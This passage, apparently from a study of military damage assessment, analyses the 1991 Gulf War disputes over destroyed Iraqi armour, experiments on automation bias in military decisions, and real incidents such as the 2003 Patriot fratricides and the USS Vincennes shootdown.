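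The formula also fails when the error rates differ between groups. Suppose the 1,000 vehicles are split evenly between the front, where 350 are destroyed, and the rear, where 50 are. At the front, wrecks surround the intact vehicles, and the software falsely reports 40 percent of the intact vehicles as destroyed. In the rear, it falsely reports 10 percent. With the average of those rates, 25 percent, the formula estimates that 33 percent of all the vehicles are destroyed instead of the true 40 percent, because most of the intact vehicles are in the rear, where the false-report rate is lower. Correcting each group separately gives the right answer.

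If the detection rate is close to the false-positive rate, the formula divides by a number near zero, so a small change in the reports produces a large change in the result. A negative result is a sign that at least one of the assumed rates is wrong. No version of the formula corrects for duplicates, decoys or a bad estimate of how many vehicles the enemy started with.

### The 50 percent goal in the 1991 Gulf War

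After Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition planned to bomb the Iraqi army and then attack it on the ground. U.S. Army planners assumed that the bombing would halve the Iraqis' fighting power before the ground attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official study directed by Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University, calls it remarkable that the Army believed this was possible and that the Air Force agreed to try.

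The air planners could not count fighting power, so they aimed to destroy half of Iraq's armour and artillery. They expected this to take six to nine days, with up to 1,500 strike sorties a day. The bombing began on 17 January 1991, but many aircraft were hunting Scud missiles or attacking airfields, and the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait faced only about 200 sorties a day for the first ten days. The average for the war was 500 to 600 a day.

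Accuracy was also poor at first. Crews often released their bombs from above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the nominal error of unguided bombs ranged from 320 to 1,040 feet, depending on the aircraft. In early February, F-111F bomber crews found that their infrared sensors could pick out tanks against the cooler sand at night. They began dropping laser-guided bombs on single tanks, a tactic they called "tank plinking", and the number of reported kills rose steadily.

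### Changing credits and rival counts

The Army changed its rules for counting destroyed vehicles while the bombing was still under way. Its intelligence officers at first accepted 75 percent of the vehicles that pilots of A-10 attack aircraft said they had destroyed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways*. The A-10 had no gun camera to check those claims. CIA officials with access to satellite photographs complained that the claims were far too high, and by the end of the war the Army was counting only a third of them. This change alone would have cut the official tally for 100 claimed tanks from 75 to 33.

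The Army counted only half of the claims made by F-111F crews, even though they had video of their bombs exploding. It ignored claims from pilots of several other aircraft, including the F-16 and the B-52. The Marines, who covered another part of the front, had no formal rule for discounting claims. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, combined the Army and Marine figures into its official estimate.

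A fixed credit is a crude correction because it removes some false claims but adds nothing for tanks that crews destroyed without knowing it. It also assumes that the share of true claims stays the same, although crews hit more wrecks by mistake as the number of wrecks grows. The U.S. Air Force survey found that crews attacked decoys and vehicles that had already been destroyed.

The counts on 23 February, the day before the ground offensive, were far apart:

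| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command | 1,688 (39%) | 929 (32%) | 1,452 (47%) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 685 (16%) | 373 (13%) | 622 (20%) |
| CIA | 524 (12%) | 245 (9%) | 255 (8%) |

The organisations disagreed mostly because they accepted different evidence. The Washington agencies relied mainly on satellites and other national sources and left out pilots' reports. But destroyed tanks were hard to identify from above, because a guided weapon may leave only a small hole and most Iraqi tanks sat motionless behind earth banks whether they worked or not. The CIA's figure was therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. At the end of January, after two weeks of bombing, the agency had found no destroyed tanks in the divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops.

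The dispute reached the White House in February. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led Central Command, had already lost confidence in the numbers and refused to show percentages of destroyed equipment in his briefings. His staff instead gave each Iraqi division a colour showing whether its effectiveness was above 75 percent, 50 to 75 percent, or below 50 percent. Because the colours also took account of desertions and the analysts' judgement, they described an army better than the equipment percentages did, but they were harder to check.

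### What the post-war counts found

After the war, the House Armed Services Committee examined the three armoured and mechanised divisions of the Republican Guard as a test case. Its 1993 report called damage assessment the greatest failure of American intelligence in the war, according to the Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993). Analysts had compared Central Command's estimate for those divisions with aerial photographs:

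| Republican Guard heavy divisions | Central Command's estimate | Count from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks destroyed | 388 | 166 |
| Armoured personnel carriers destroyed | 142 | 203 |
| Total | 530 | 369 |

The committee said Central Command had overstated the number of tanks by 100 to 134 percent. The table gives the higher figure, but it also shows that Central Command missed 61 destroyed personnel carriers. Pilots had probably mistaken some of these for tanks. Even if they had mistaken all 61, the corrected estimate would have been 327 tanks, nearly twice the number in the photographs.

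The survey's findings for the whole area were milder. It estimated that Central Command's counts of destroyed tanks and artillery pieces were each about 300 too high. But Iraq had also started with fewer weapons than Central Command thought, including 3,475 tanks rather than nearly 4,300. For tanks, these two large errors nearly cancelled out. Subtracting 300 from the count of 1,688 and dividing by the true total gives 40 percent, compared with the original 39.

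The survey calls this a general estimate, and the figures for the three Guard divisions suggest that it may be too high. If Central Command had overcounted tanks everywhere by as much as it did there, the true figure would have been about 720 tanks, or 21 percent. The overcount was probably smaller elsewhere, since Guard divisions had better air defences and stronger earth banks than most. The true figure seems likely to be between 21 and 40 percent, below the goal of 50 percent.

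Inspections on the ground did little to settle the matter. The largest team found only 163 of the roughly 2,630 tanks that Iraq had lost by the end of the war. Seventy-eight of those it found had not been hit, which suggests that their crews had abandoned them. The team worked only in the east, although prisoners described the heaviest losses from bombing in the west. By then Central Command had estimated that air and ground forces had destroyed or captured 3,847 tanks, 372 more than Iraq had in the area when the bombing started.

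### How far the count governed the decision

The ground offensive began on 24 February, although Central Command's own count was below 50 percent for tanks, personnel carriers and artillery, so the goal can't have been a strict condition. It may have been met where it mattered most for breaking through, since Central Command rated nearly all the front-line divisions below 50 percent effective and most rear divisions above 75 percent.

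Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, thought Schwarzkopf paid more attention to the number of strikes on a division than to the reported damage. Strike counts are usually a poor measure of success, but they may have been a reasonable guide here, because weeks of bombing wore down Iraqi soldiers even where it missed their tanks.

The count more clearly influenced what the aircraft attacked. The survey calls it ironic that Horner felt he had to use some of his most accurate bombers on tanks to satisfy the counting criteria. The generals who would lead the ground attack worried more about artillery, which could fire on their troops, possibly with chemical shells, as they crossed the minefields. Armour was only fifth on the Army's list of priorities. Lieutenant General Walter Boomer of the Marines listened to his pilots' radio traffic to make sure they were attacking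 guns. Ground commanders also asked for B-52 raids, whose effects nobody could count.

The count was also too slow for some decisions. Shortly before the offensive, VII Corps, the main armoured force, asked for more strikes on two Iraqi divisions still rated above 50 percent. One of them, the 47th, seemed to have more than 200 guns, compared with 72 in a normal Iraqi division. On the night of 22 February, F-111F crews claimed more than 100 of the guns, but the Army had not yet credited those kills when the ground war began. VII Corps crossed the minefields about 36 hours after the raid, and the Iraqi artillery did not fire. The bombs may have destroyed the guns, or the Iraqi crews may have abandoned them.

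The Christian Science Monitor concluded that the overestimate did no harm because American firepower was so much greater than Iraq's. That is probably right about the outcome, but such a large advantage makes 1991 a poor test of the method. Against an army that was ready to fight, a commander who believed a count twice the true figure could have sent troops into a battle they weren't strong enough to win.

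### What else a decision to attack needs

An army may fight well after losing half its tanks or surrender with most of them intact, so the commander also needs to know how many soldiers remain and whether they intend to fight. American officials had said that Iraq had more than 500,000 troops in the area. A congressional study later found there may have been as few as 183,000 when the ground war began (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The survey estimates 200,000 to 222,000, after 10,000 to 12,000 deaths from the bombing and 84,000 to 100,000 desertions during the air war. An assessment based on vehicles would have missed most of these losses.

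Prisoners and deserters were the best source on morale. Those from the front-line divisions told interrogators that most of their comrades would surrender at the first chance, which turned out to be true. Deserters may exaggerate how many others want to leave, but these accounts came from many units.

Supplies need a separate assessment because soldiers can go hungry while their army has plenty of food in its depots. Iraq had enough stocks in the area, but air attacks had destroyed perhaps half of the trucks that carried them to the troops. One captured officer said he had 10 of his 80 trucks left, and that his division commander had told him to deliver the supplies anyway.

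The commander also has to judge whether the enemy's reserves could move and work together. Iraqi divisions had buried telephone wire between their positions and repaired it within a day when bombs cut it. On the eve of the offensive, a briefing for the President described Iraqi command and control as largely intact. That was a fair description while units stayed in place, but once they moved, they lost the wire and had to use radios that the coalition could jam. Iraqi units had shown a sign of this difficulty weeks earlier, when they got lost in the desert around the Saudi town of Khafji.

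The location of the surviving weapons can matter more than their number. Destroying half the vehicles in every division leaves the same total as destroying all of them in half the divisions, but ground forces would face a very different battle. In 1991, bombing hurt the front-line infantry most and the Republican Guard least. This helped the coalition break through but let much of Iraq's best force escape. The Guard had 27 percent of the tanks before the war and 39 percent of those that survived it.

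None of this covers the attacker's own needs: fuel, ammunition, routes through the minefields and, if possible, surprise. Waiting for a better count is also risky. Coalition commanders feared that Iraq would leave the war early with much of its army intact, and on 21 February Soviet diplomats proposed a ceasefire in return for an Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait.

A commander can reduce the risk by committing forces in stages and watching how the enemy responds. VII Corps was due to attack a day after the Marines and the troops in the far west, mainly so that the earlier attacks would draw Iraqi reserves in the wrong direction. But the first units met so little resistance that Schwarzkopf feared the Marines would drive the Iraqis out of Kuwait before VII Corps could cut them off. He ordered the corps to attack that same afternoon.

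## What experiments show about automation bias

Analysts who know a program's error rates may still accept labels they had reason to doubt, or reject labels they should have believed. Several recent experiments have measured how people treat machine advice in military tasks, and the results conflict. In one, a robot disagreed with participants at random, and they gave up their own answer in about two thirds of those cases. In another, trainee officers made much the same decisions to shoot whether the labels on their screen were right, wrong or missing. The results probably differ mainly because of how well participants could see the answer for themselves.

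### Early research

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without it did better at monitoring than those with it. Those with the computer missed events it didn't flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

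Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied military decision aids, applied the idea to decisions under time pressure. In 2004 she warned against leaving most of a decision to automation in military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable. In 2006 she wrote about "moral buffering". *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, explains that moral buffering lets operators who hand a decision to a machine share the blame with it, so they feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly.

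This work started the field, but it predates software that learns to read images, so the newer experiments are better evidence of how people treat such software.

### The aircraft task in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, including Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They had five practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. The last five rounds were harder because more of the aircraft was hidden.

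After most answers, a "team member" offered its own identification. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how this depended on people's background in AI, which they measured with a quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. Their statistical model predicts that people with the least background change their answer 20 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version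 of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The curve measures how much the advice influenced people, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much, because someone who dropped a wrong answer for correct advice used the AI well. Few participants scored near the top of the scale. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The predicted fall to 16 percent depends on these few high scorers and on a formula that assumes a single smooth bend.

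Some simpler results from the same survey are easier to interpret:

- People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.
- Each extra correct answer in practice made a change after AI advice about one point less likely.
- A well-tested human analyst was the most persuasive adviser, but among advisers still in testing, people preferred the AI.

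All these effects are small, but the first two fit the idea that people rely on advice when they are unsure of their own answer.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure errors rather than changes of mind, they looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

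The cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 percent. The civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 percent. But a regression in the same study predicts rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, about twice the observed rates.

The two sets of figures have different denominators. The lower percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The regression covers only the trials in which the advice was wrong. Halving the denominators of the lower percentages gives 20 of 258, or 7.8 percent, for the cadets and 143 of 796, or 18.0 percent, for the civilians. These are close to the regression's figures, which also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

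Even in many of the wrong-advice trials, the AI couldn't have misled the participant. There were only two possible answers, so the wrong advice agreed with anyone who had started with the wrong one. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent. If their initial answers in the later trials were right equally often, the cadets started with the right answer and then received wrong advice about 199 times, and the civilians about 414 times.

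| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Right answers given up on wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Regression's prediction for wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rough share of trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | 10% | 35% |

The last row is only an estimate, because the practice rounds had no time limit. It comes closest to measuring how often bad advice makes people give up a correct judgement, which is what a commander would want to know.

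### How the study counts aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that the cadets were no better than the civilians in this respect. Both conclusions are unreliable because the measure of algorithm aversion appears to include people who had been right all along.

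The study defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and kept that answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as rejecting correct advice.

The published counts support this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials. The study's total is 516, so it can't have left out the trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. The advice would have been right in about 258 of the 516, and the study counts 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, as aversion. Cadets who got 77 percent right in practice are very unlikely to have started with the wrong answer that often.

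A rough correction is to subtract the cases in which people were probably right already. That leaves about 30 real refusals among the cadets (6 percent of their trials) and about 300 among the civilians (19 percent). On these figures, the civilians turned down useful advice about three times as often, whereas the published percentages show no difference. The correction again assumes that practice accuracy carried over to the timed rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

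### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' lower error rate on wrong advice is a more solid result, but its cause is unclear because they were also much better at the task. The civilians' 52 percent is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system said to be extensively tested. Some of the civilians' 143 errors may therefore have been sensible decisions that turned out badly. The regression adjusts for practice scores and still finds a difference between the groups, although five practice rounds are a crude test of skill.

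Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, while saying that they can't prove it. The AI part of that explanation gets little support from their own regression, in which neither background in AI nor opinions about it predicted errors. The groups also differed in other ways:

- The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became far more familiar in between.
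- The civilians came from nine countries, and 57 percent were women, compared with 28 percent of the cadets.
- The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as human or AI made little difference to them. The civilians reacted little to either description. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it didn't help in this experiment because the well-tested adviser's advice was also random.

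The task leaves out much of what makes military judgement hard; for example, no lives depended on the answers. Participants always answered before they saw the advice, so the study couldn't measure omission errors. The cadets were students, and experienced intelligence analysts might behave differently.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference to a machine. Participants saw eight grey images one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

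The robot's opinion was random and contradicted the participants half the time.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions on firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

The robot's appearance had little influence. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than its image on a screen. Online, people reversed 68 percent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65 percent when a machine that only displayed text did. These figures suggest that military software would not need a face or voice to be persuasive.

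Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. Participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, even though it had told them it could be wrong. But they had very little other information to use, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100.

They also had almost no chance of noticing that the robot was useless. Suppose a participant is right 72 percent of the time and a good robot 90 percent. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 32 percent of rounds, or four out of 12. The random robot disagreed in six, and few people would conclude from two extra disagreements that the machine was broken. The experiment is good evidence that people defer when they are unsure and don't know the machine's record, but weaker evidence that they would keep deferring after seeing it fail.

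In the laboratory, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident at the start (66 on average) than those who gave in (49). People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so the robot's advice was less persuasive when it pointed towards killing.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble the way armed forces identify targets. An analyst can normally look at an image for longer than 0.65 seconds and go back to it after the software has labelled it.

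### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian experiments used a more realistic picture and found no measurable reliance. In 2024, Dobos and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The participants had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. The other clips had no labels.

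The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives a longer account of the same experiments and limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The instructions may also have contributed to the result by warning participants that the labels could be wrong.

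The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, because the researchers had to divide its 972 decisions between two sets of clips and three kinds of labelling.

In the clips with a rifle or a camera, the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a camera, so the result also doesn't mean that they judged well without help. If the published estimates for the sharper footage come from a standard logit model, they imply that the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time with a rifle but only 29 percent with a camera. That would mean the trainees usually shot the person with the camera, and that a correct label didn't reliably stop them. They apparently made little use of information that could have prevented a killing, so over-reliance on the software wasn't the problem in those clips.

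### The Israeli experiments

The largest of these studies with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), also found reluctance to rely on a machine. The paper, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested how it affected strike decisions, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

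In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but adds that a single study has clear limits.

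"Aversion" here means only that people were less willing to approve strikes recommended by the system than strikes recommended by the other source. This difference doesn't establish that the rejected strikes should have gone ahead. If a strike would have killed many civilians for little gain, reluctance was the better response. Likewise, more detail closed the gap by making people about as willing to approve the system's strikes as the other source's, but they didn't necessarily approve the right ones.

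A comparison with human officers also cannot rule out over-reliance on software. Suppose participants would approve 80 percent of mistaken recommendations from officers and 70 percent of mistaken ones from software. The comparison would show algorithm aversion, even though participants accepted far too many bad recommendations from both. Ruling out over-reliance would take an experiment in which researchers know that some recommendations are wrong and participants have the evidence to notice.

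### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Other studies measure how much people trust military AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers, most aged 36 to 55, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, each officer read several descriptions of a hypothetical AI-enabled technology used in a large war and rated their trust in each version from 1 to 5. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

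Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, the average ratings included these:

| Feature | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| People and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Most of the survey's averages are on the trusting side of neutral, and in this table only the average for the deadliest outcome is below neutral. The officers seem to have had moderate trust that depended on sensible conditions. Lushenko (2024) described more doubt in *Trust but verify*, an earlier summary of the survey, writing that service members question the merits of working with machines.

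But officers' ratings of an imagined technology don't show what the same officers would do if they were tired and the screen showed a wrong label. The descriptions also told officers how many civilians and soldiers the technology would kill or save, which nobody knows before acting.

Written comments are also weak evidence against automation bias, because people who have followed bad advice can usually give reasons for their decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants considered military moral dilemmas with advice from a robot or a human. Many who had the robot questioned its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

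The link between stated trust and behaviour varies. At West Point, the cadets were less convinced than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people, and they followed wrong advice less often. But opinions about AI didn't predict errors once the regression controlled for group. In the robot experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent did reverse their answers more often. But they rated it after the task, so following it may have raised their opinion of it. An armed force that wants to know whether its analysts rely too much on software should therefore test how they respond to wrong labels, and use questionnaires as a supplement.

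### When people defer

The experiments differ in how well participants could check the machine against their own evidence.

| Experiment | What participants could check | Effect of machine advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of an image seen for 0.65 seconds | 58–67% of answers reversed on disagreement |
| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | A mostly visible aircraft and a guide they used poorly | Roughly 35% of right answers given up on wrong advice |
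| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | The same aircraft and guide, which they used well | Roughly 10% of right answers given up on wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | A 20-second video of the person | No significant effect |

The pattern fits the idea that people weigh advice against their own certainty. The table can't prove this because the studies differ in many other ways, but the confidence ratings in the robot experiments and the results from the harder rounds of the nine-country survey also suggest it.

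The Israeli result fits less well. Participants probably couldn't check the intelligence behind a strike, yet they relied less on the system than on human officers. This may be because approving the system's recommendation meant agreeing to kill people, and refusing was the cautious option. The robot experiments also found that people were more hesitant to accept advice that pointed towards killing.

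If both patterns carry over to damage assessment, analysts would correct software fairly well when they can see the answer, for example when it labels an open runway crater as repaired. They would defer more when the target is a buried hall or a hangar with an intact roof. Image software also has the least useful evidence about those targets, so analysts would be least critical of it where it is most likely to be wrong.

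Which label the system gives could also matter. Accepting "not destroyed" may lead to another strike, while accepting "destroyed" lets the staff leave the target alone. People who hesitate to kill may therefore question "not destroyed" labels more closely. That would protect civilians near the target, but false "destroyed" labels, which already tend to go uncorrected for longer, would then get less scrutiny. A staff whose own troops are under fire might instead question "destroyed" labels more closely.

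### No test with damage images

None of these experiments involved damage assessment. Participants identified aircraft, remembered symbols, decided whether to shoot, approved strikes or rated technologies. Damage assessment differs in ways that could change the results. For instance, UNKNOWN is sometimes the right answer, whereas participants in the aircraft and robot tasks had to choose between two labels. Analysts work in teams and may have hours to request another image. They may also receive advice as a paragraph from a language model, which can sound more certain than the image justifies, while the advice in the aircraft, robot and video experiments was essentially a single label.

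Reading medical images is probably the closest civilian parallel, because a specialist there also looks for small signs of harm with software that marks or grades them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 study, ran three experiments in which people classified medical-themed images. Some had help from an AI that consistently mislabelled one type of image. When the researchers took the AI away, the people who had used it kept making its mistake. The errors didn't fade as they continued alone, and they spread to ambiguous images, which suggests the participants had learned a wrong rule from the software.

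The task was an exercise, not real diagnosis, so it can't show how experienced radiologists would behave. But the effect would be serious for damage assessment. Guo and colleagues found that many damage classifiers judge a building partly by its neighbours. An analyst who has worked with such a program for months might start to do the same without noticing. If the staff then asked that analyst to check the program or label new images to retrain it, the analyst's judgements would repeat the program's error and appear to confirm it.

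### Why accurate software can lead to more missed errors

Better software may not make automation bias less of a problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The likely reason is that checking becomes less rewarding as the software improves. Suppose an analyst needs twenty minutes to check a site properly. If the software is right 80 percent of the time, the analyst finds an error every hour and 40 minutes on average. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the average is one error every 33 hours, which is most of a working week. An analyst who has gone days without finding an error will be tempted to check less carefully, especially with other sites waiting.

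*The Development of Overtrust* simulates this temptation with a pet-feeding robot. Participants imagined that they were on holiday and had left their cat with the robot. They could call to check that it had fed the cat, but would then miss something more enjoyable, such as a jungle trip. After several successful feedings the robot failed, and anyone who had skipped the check didn't find out. The habit is hard to prevent partly because skipping a check on a machine that has always worked is understandable.

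Whether the final assessment gets worse depends on how fast vigilance falls. The catch rates in this example are invented:

| Software accuracy | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Share the analyst catches | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| 95%, analyst still careful | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 95%, analyst relaxed | 50 | 20% | 40 |

In the last row the software makes half as many errors as in the first, but more errors reach the commander. The better software leaves no more errors than the old one only if the analyst catches at least 40 percent of its wrong labels. A large enough improvement removes the problem, since software with only 20 wrong labels per 1,000 would leave fewer than 30 even if nobody checked the labels.

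The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Software that has learned to ignore soot and shadows will still fail on targets whose damage isn't visible from above, and an analyst looking at the same image may miss that damage too.

Omission errors probably depend even more on habit, because an analyst gets no sign that the software has missed a site. Of the experiments described here, only the 1999 one measured them.

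The recent experiments provide little evidence about how reliance grows over time. In the aircraft and robot tasks, the advice was right only about half the time, and participants received it no more than a dozen times. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. An analyst who has seen thousands of mostly correct labels over several months may well check the next one less carefully than the cadets checked theirs.

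## Over-reliance and misplaced distrust in real operations

Unlike the experiments, official inquiries into military disasters cover trained crews who faced real danger and used systems they had worked with for years. The clearest cases of automation bias are two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft, and even there investigators traced the operators' trust in the machine to their training. In other incidents, people misreported correct data, saw what they expected in a video, or may have followed orders that left no time for checking. These cases can show how such failures happen but not how often, because armed forces don't investigate the ordinary days on which an operator catches an error.

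### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

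The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including these:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
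- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.
- Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American inquiry gave more weight to the aircraft's faulty equipment. It found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

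In the second incident, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. According to a December 2004 newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, investigators attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. American units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. That is only one mistake per 20,500 sorties, but 18 percent of the American engagements. The only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

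The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation", asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how it had developed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports what the laboratory found. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training never covered this. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely of fixed drills, and the Army often gave inexperienced people the key positions.

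Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. That seems right. The crews trusted the software more than its accuracy warranted, but nobody had told them how it failed, and the lack of a reply from the Tornado appeared to confirm what the screen showed.

### The USS *Vincennes*

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system, and Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances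 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the recordings with what the crew reported:

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet at launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that civilian aircraft use | Also a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The wrong code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner on a separate device for reading such signals, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept reading signals from the airport as the airliner flew away. He announced a possible F-14. Another operator, now convinced that a fighter was attacking, began calling out a falling altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts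 information to fit what they expect. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

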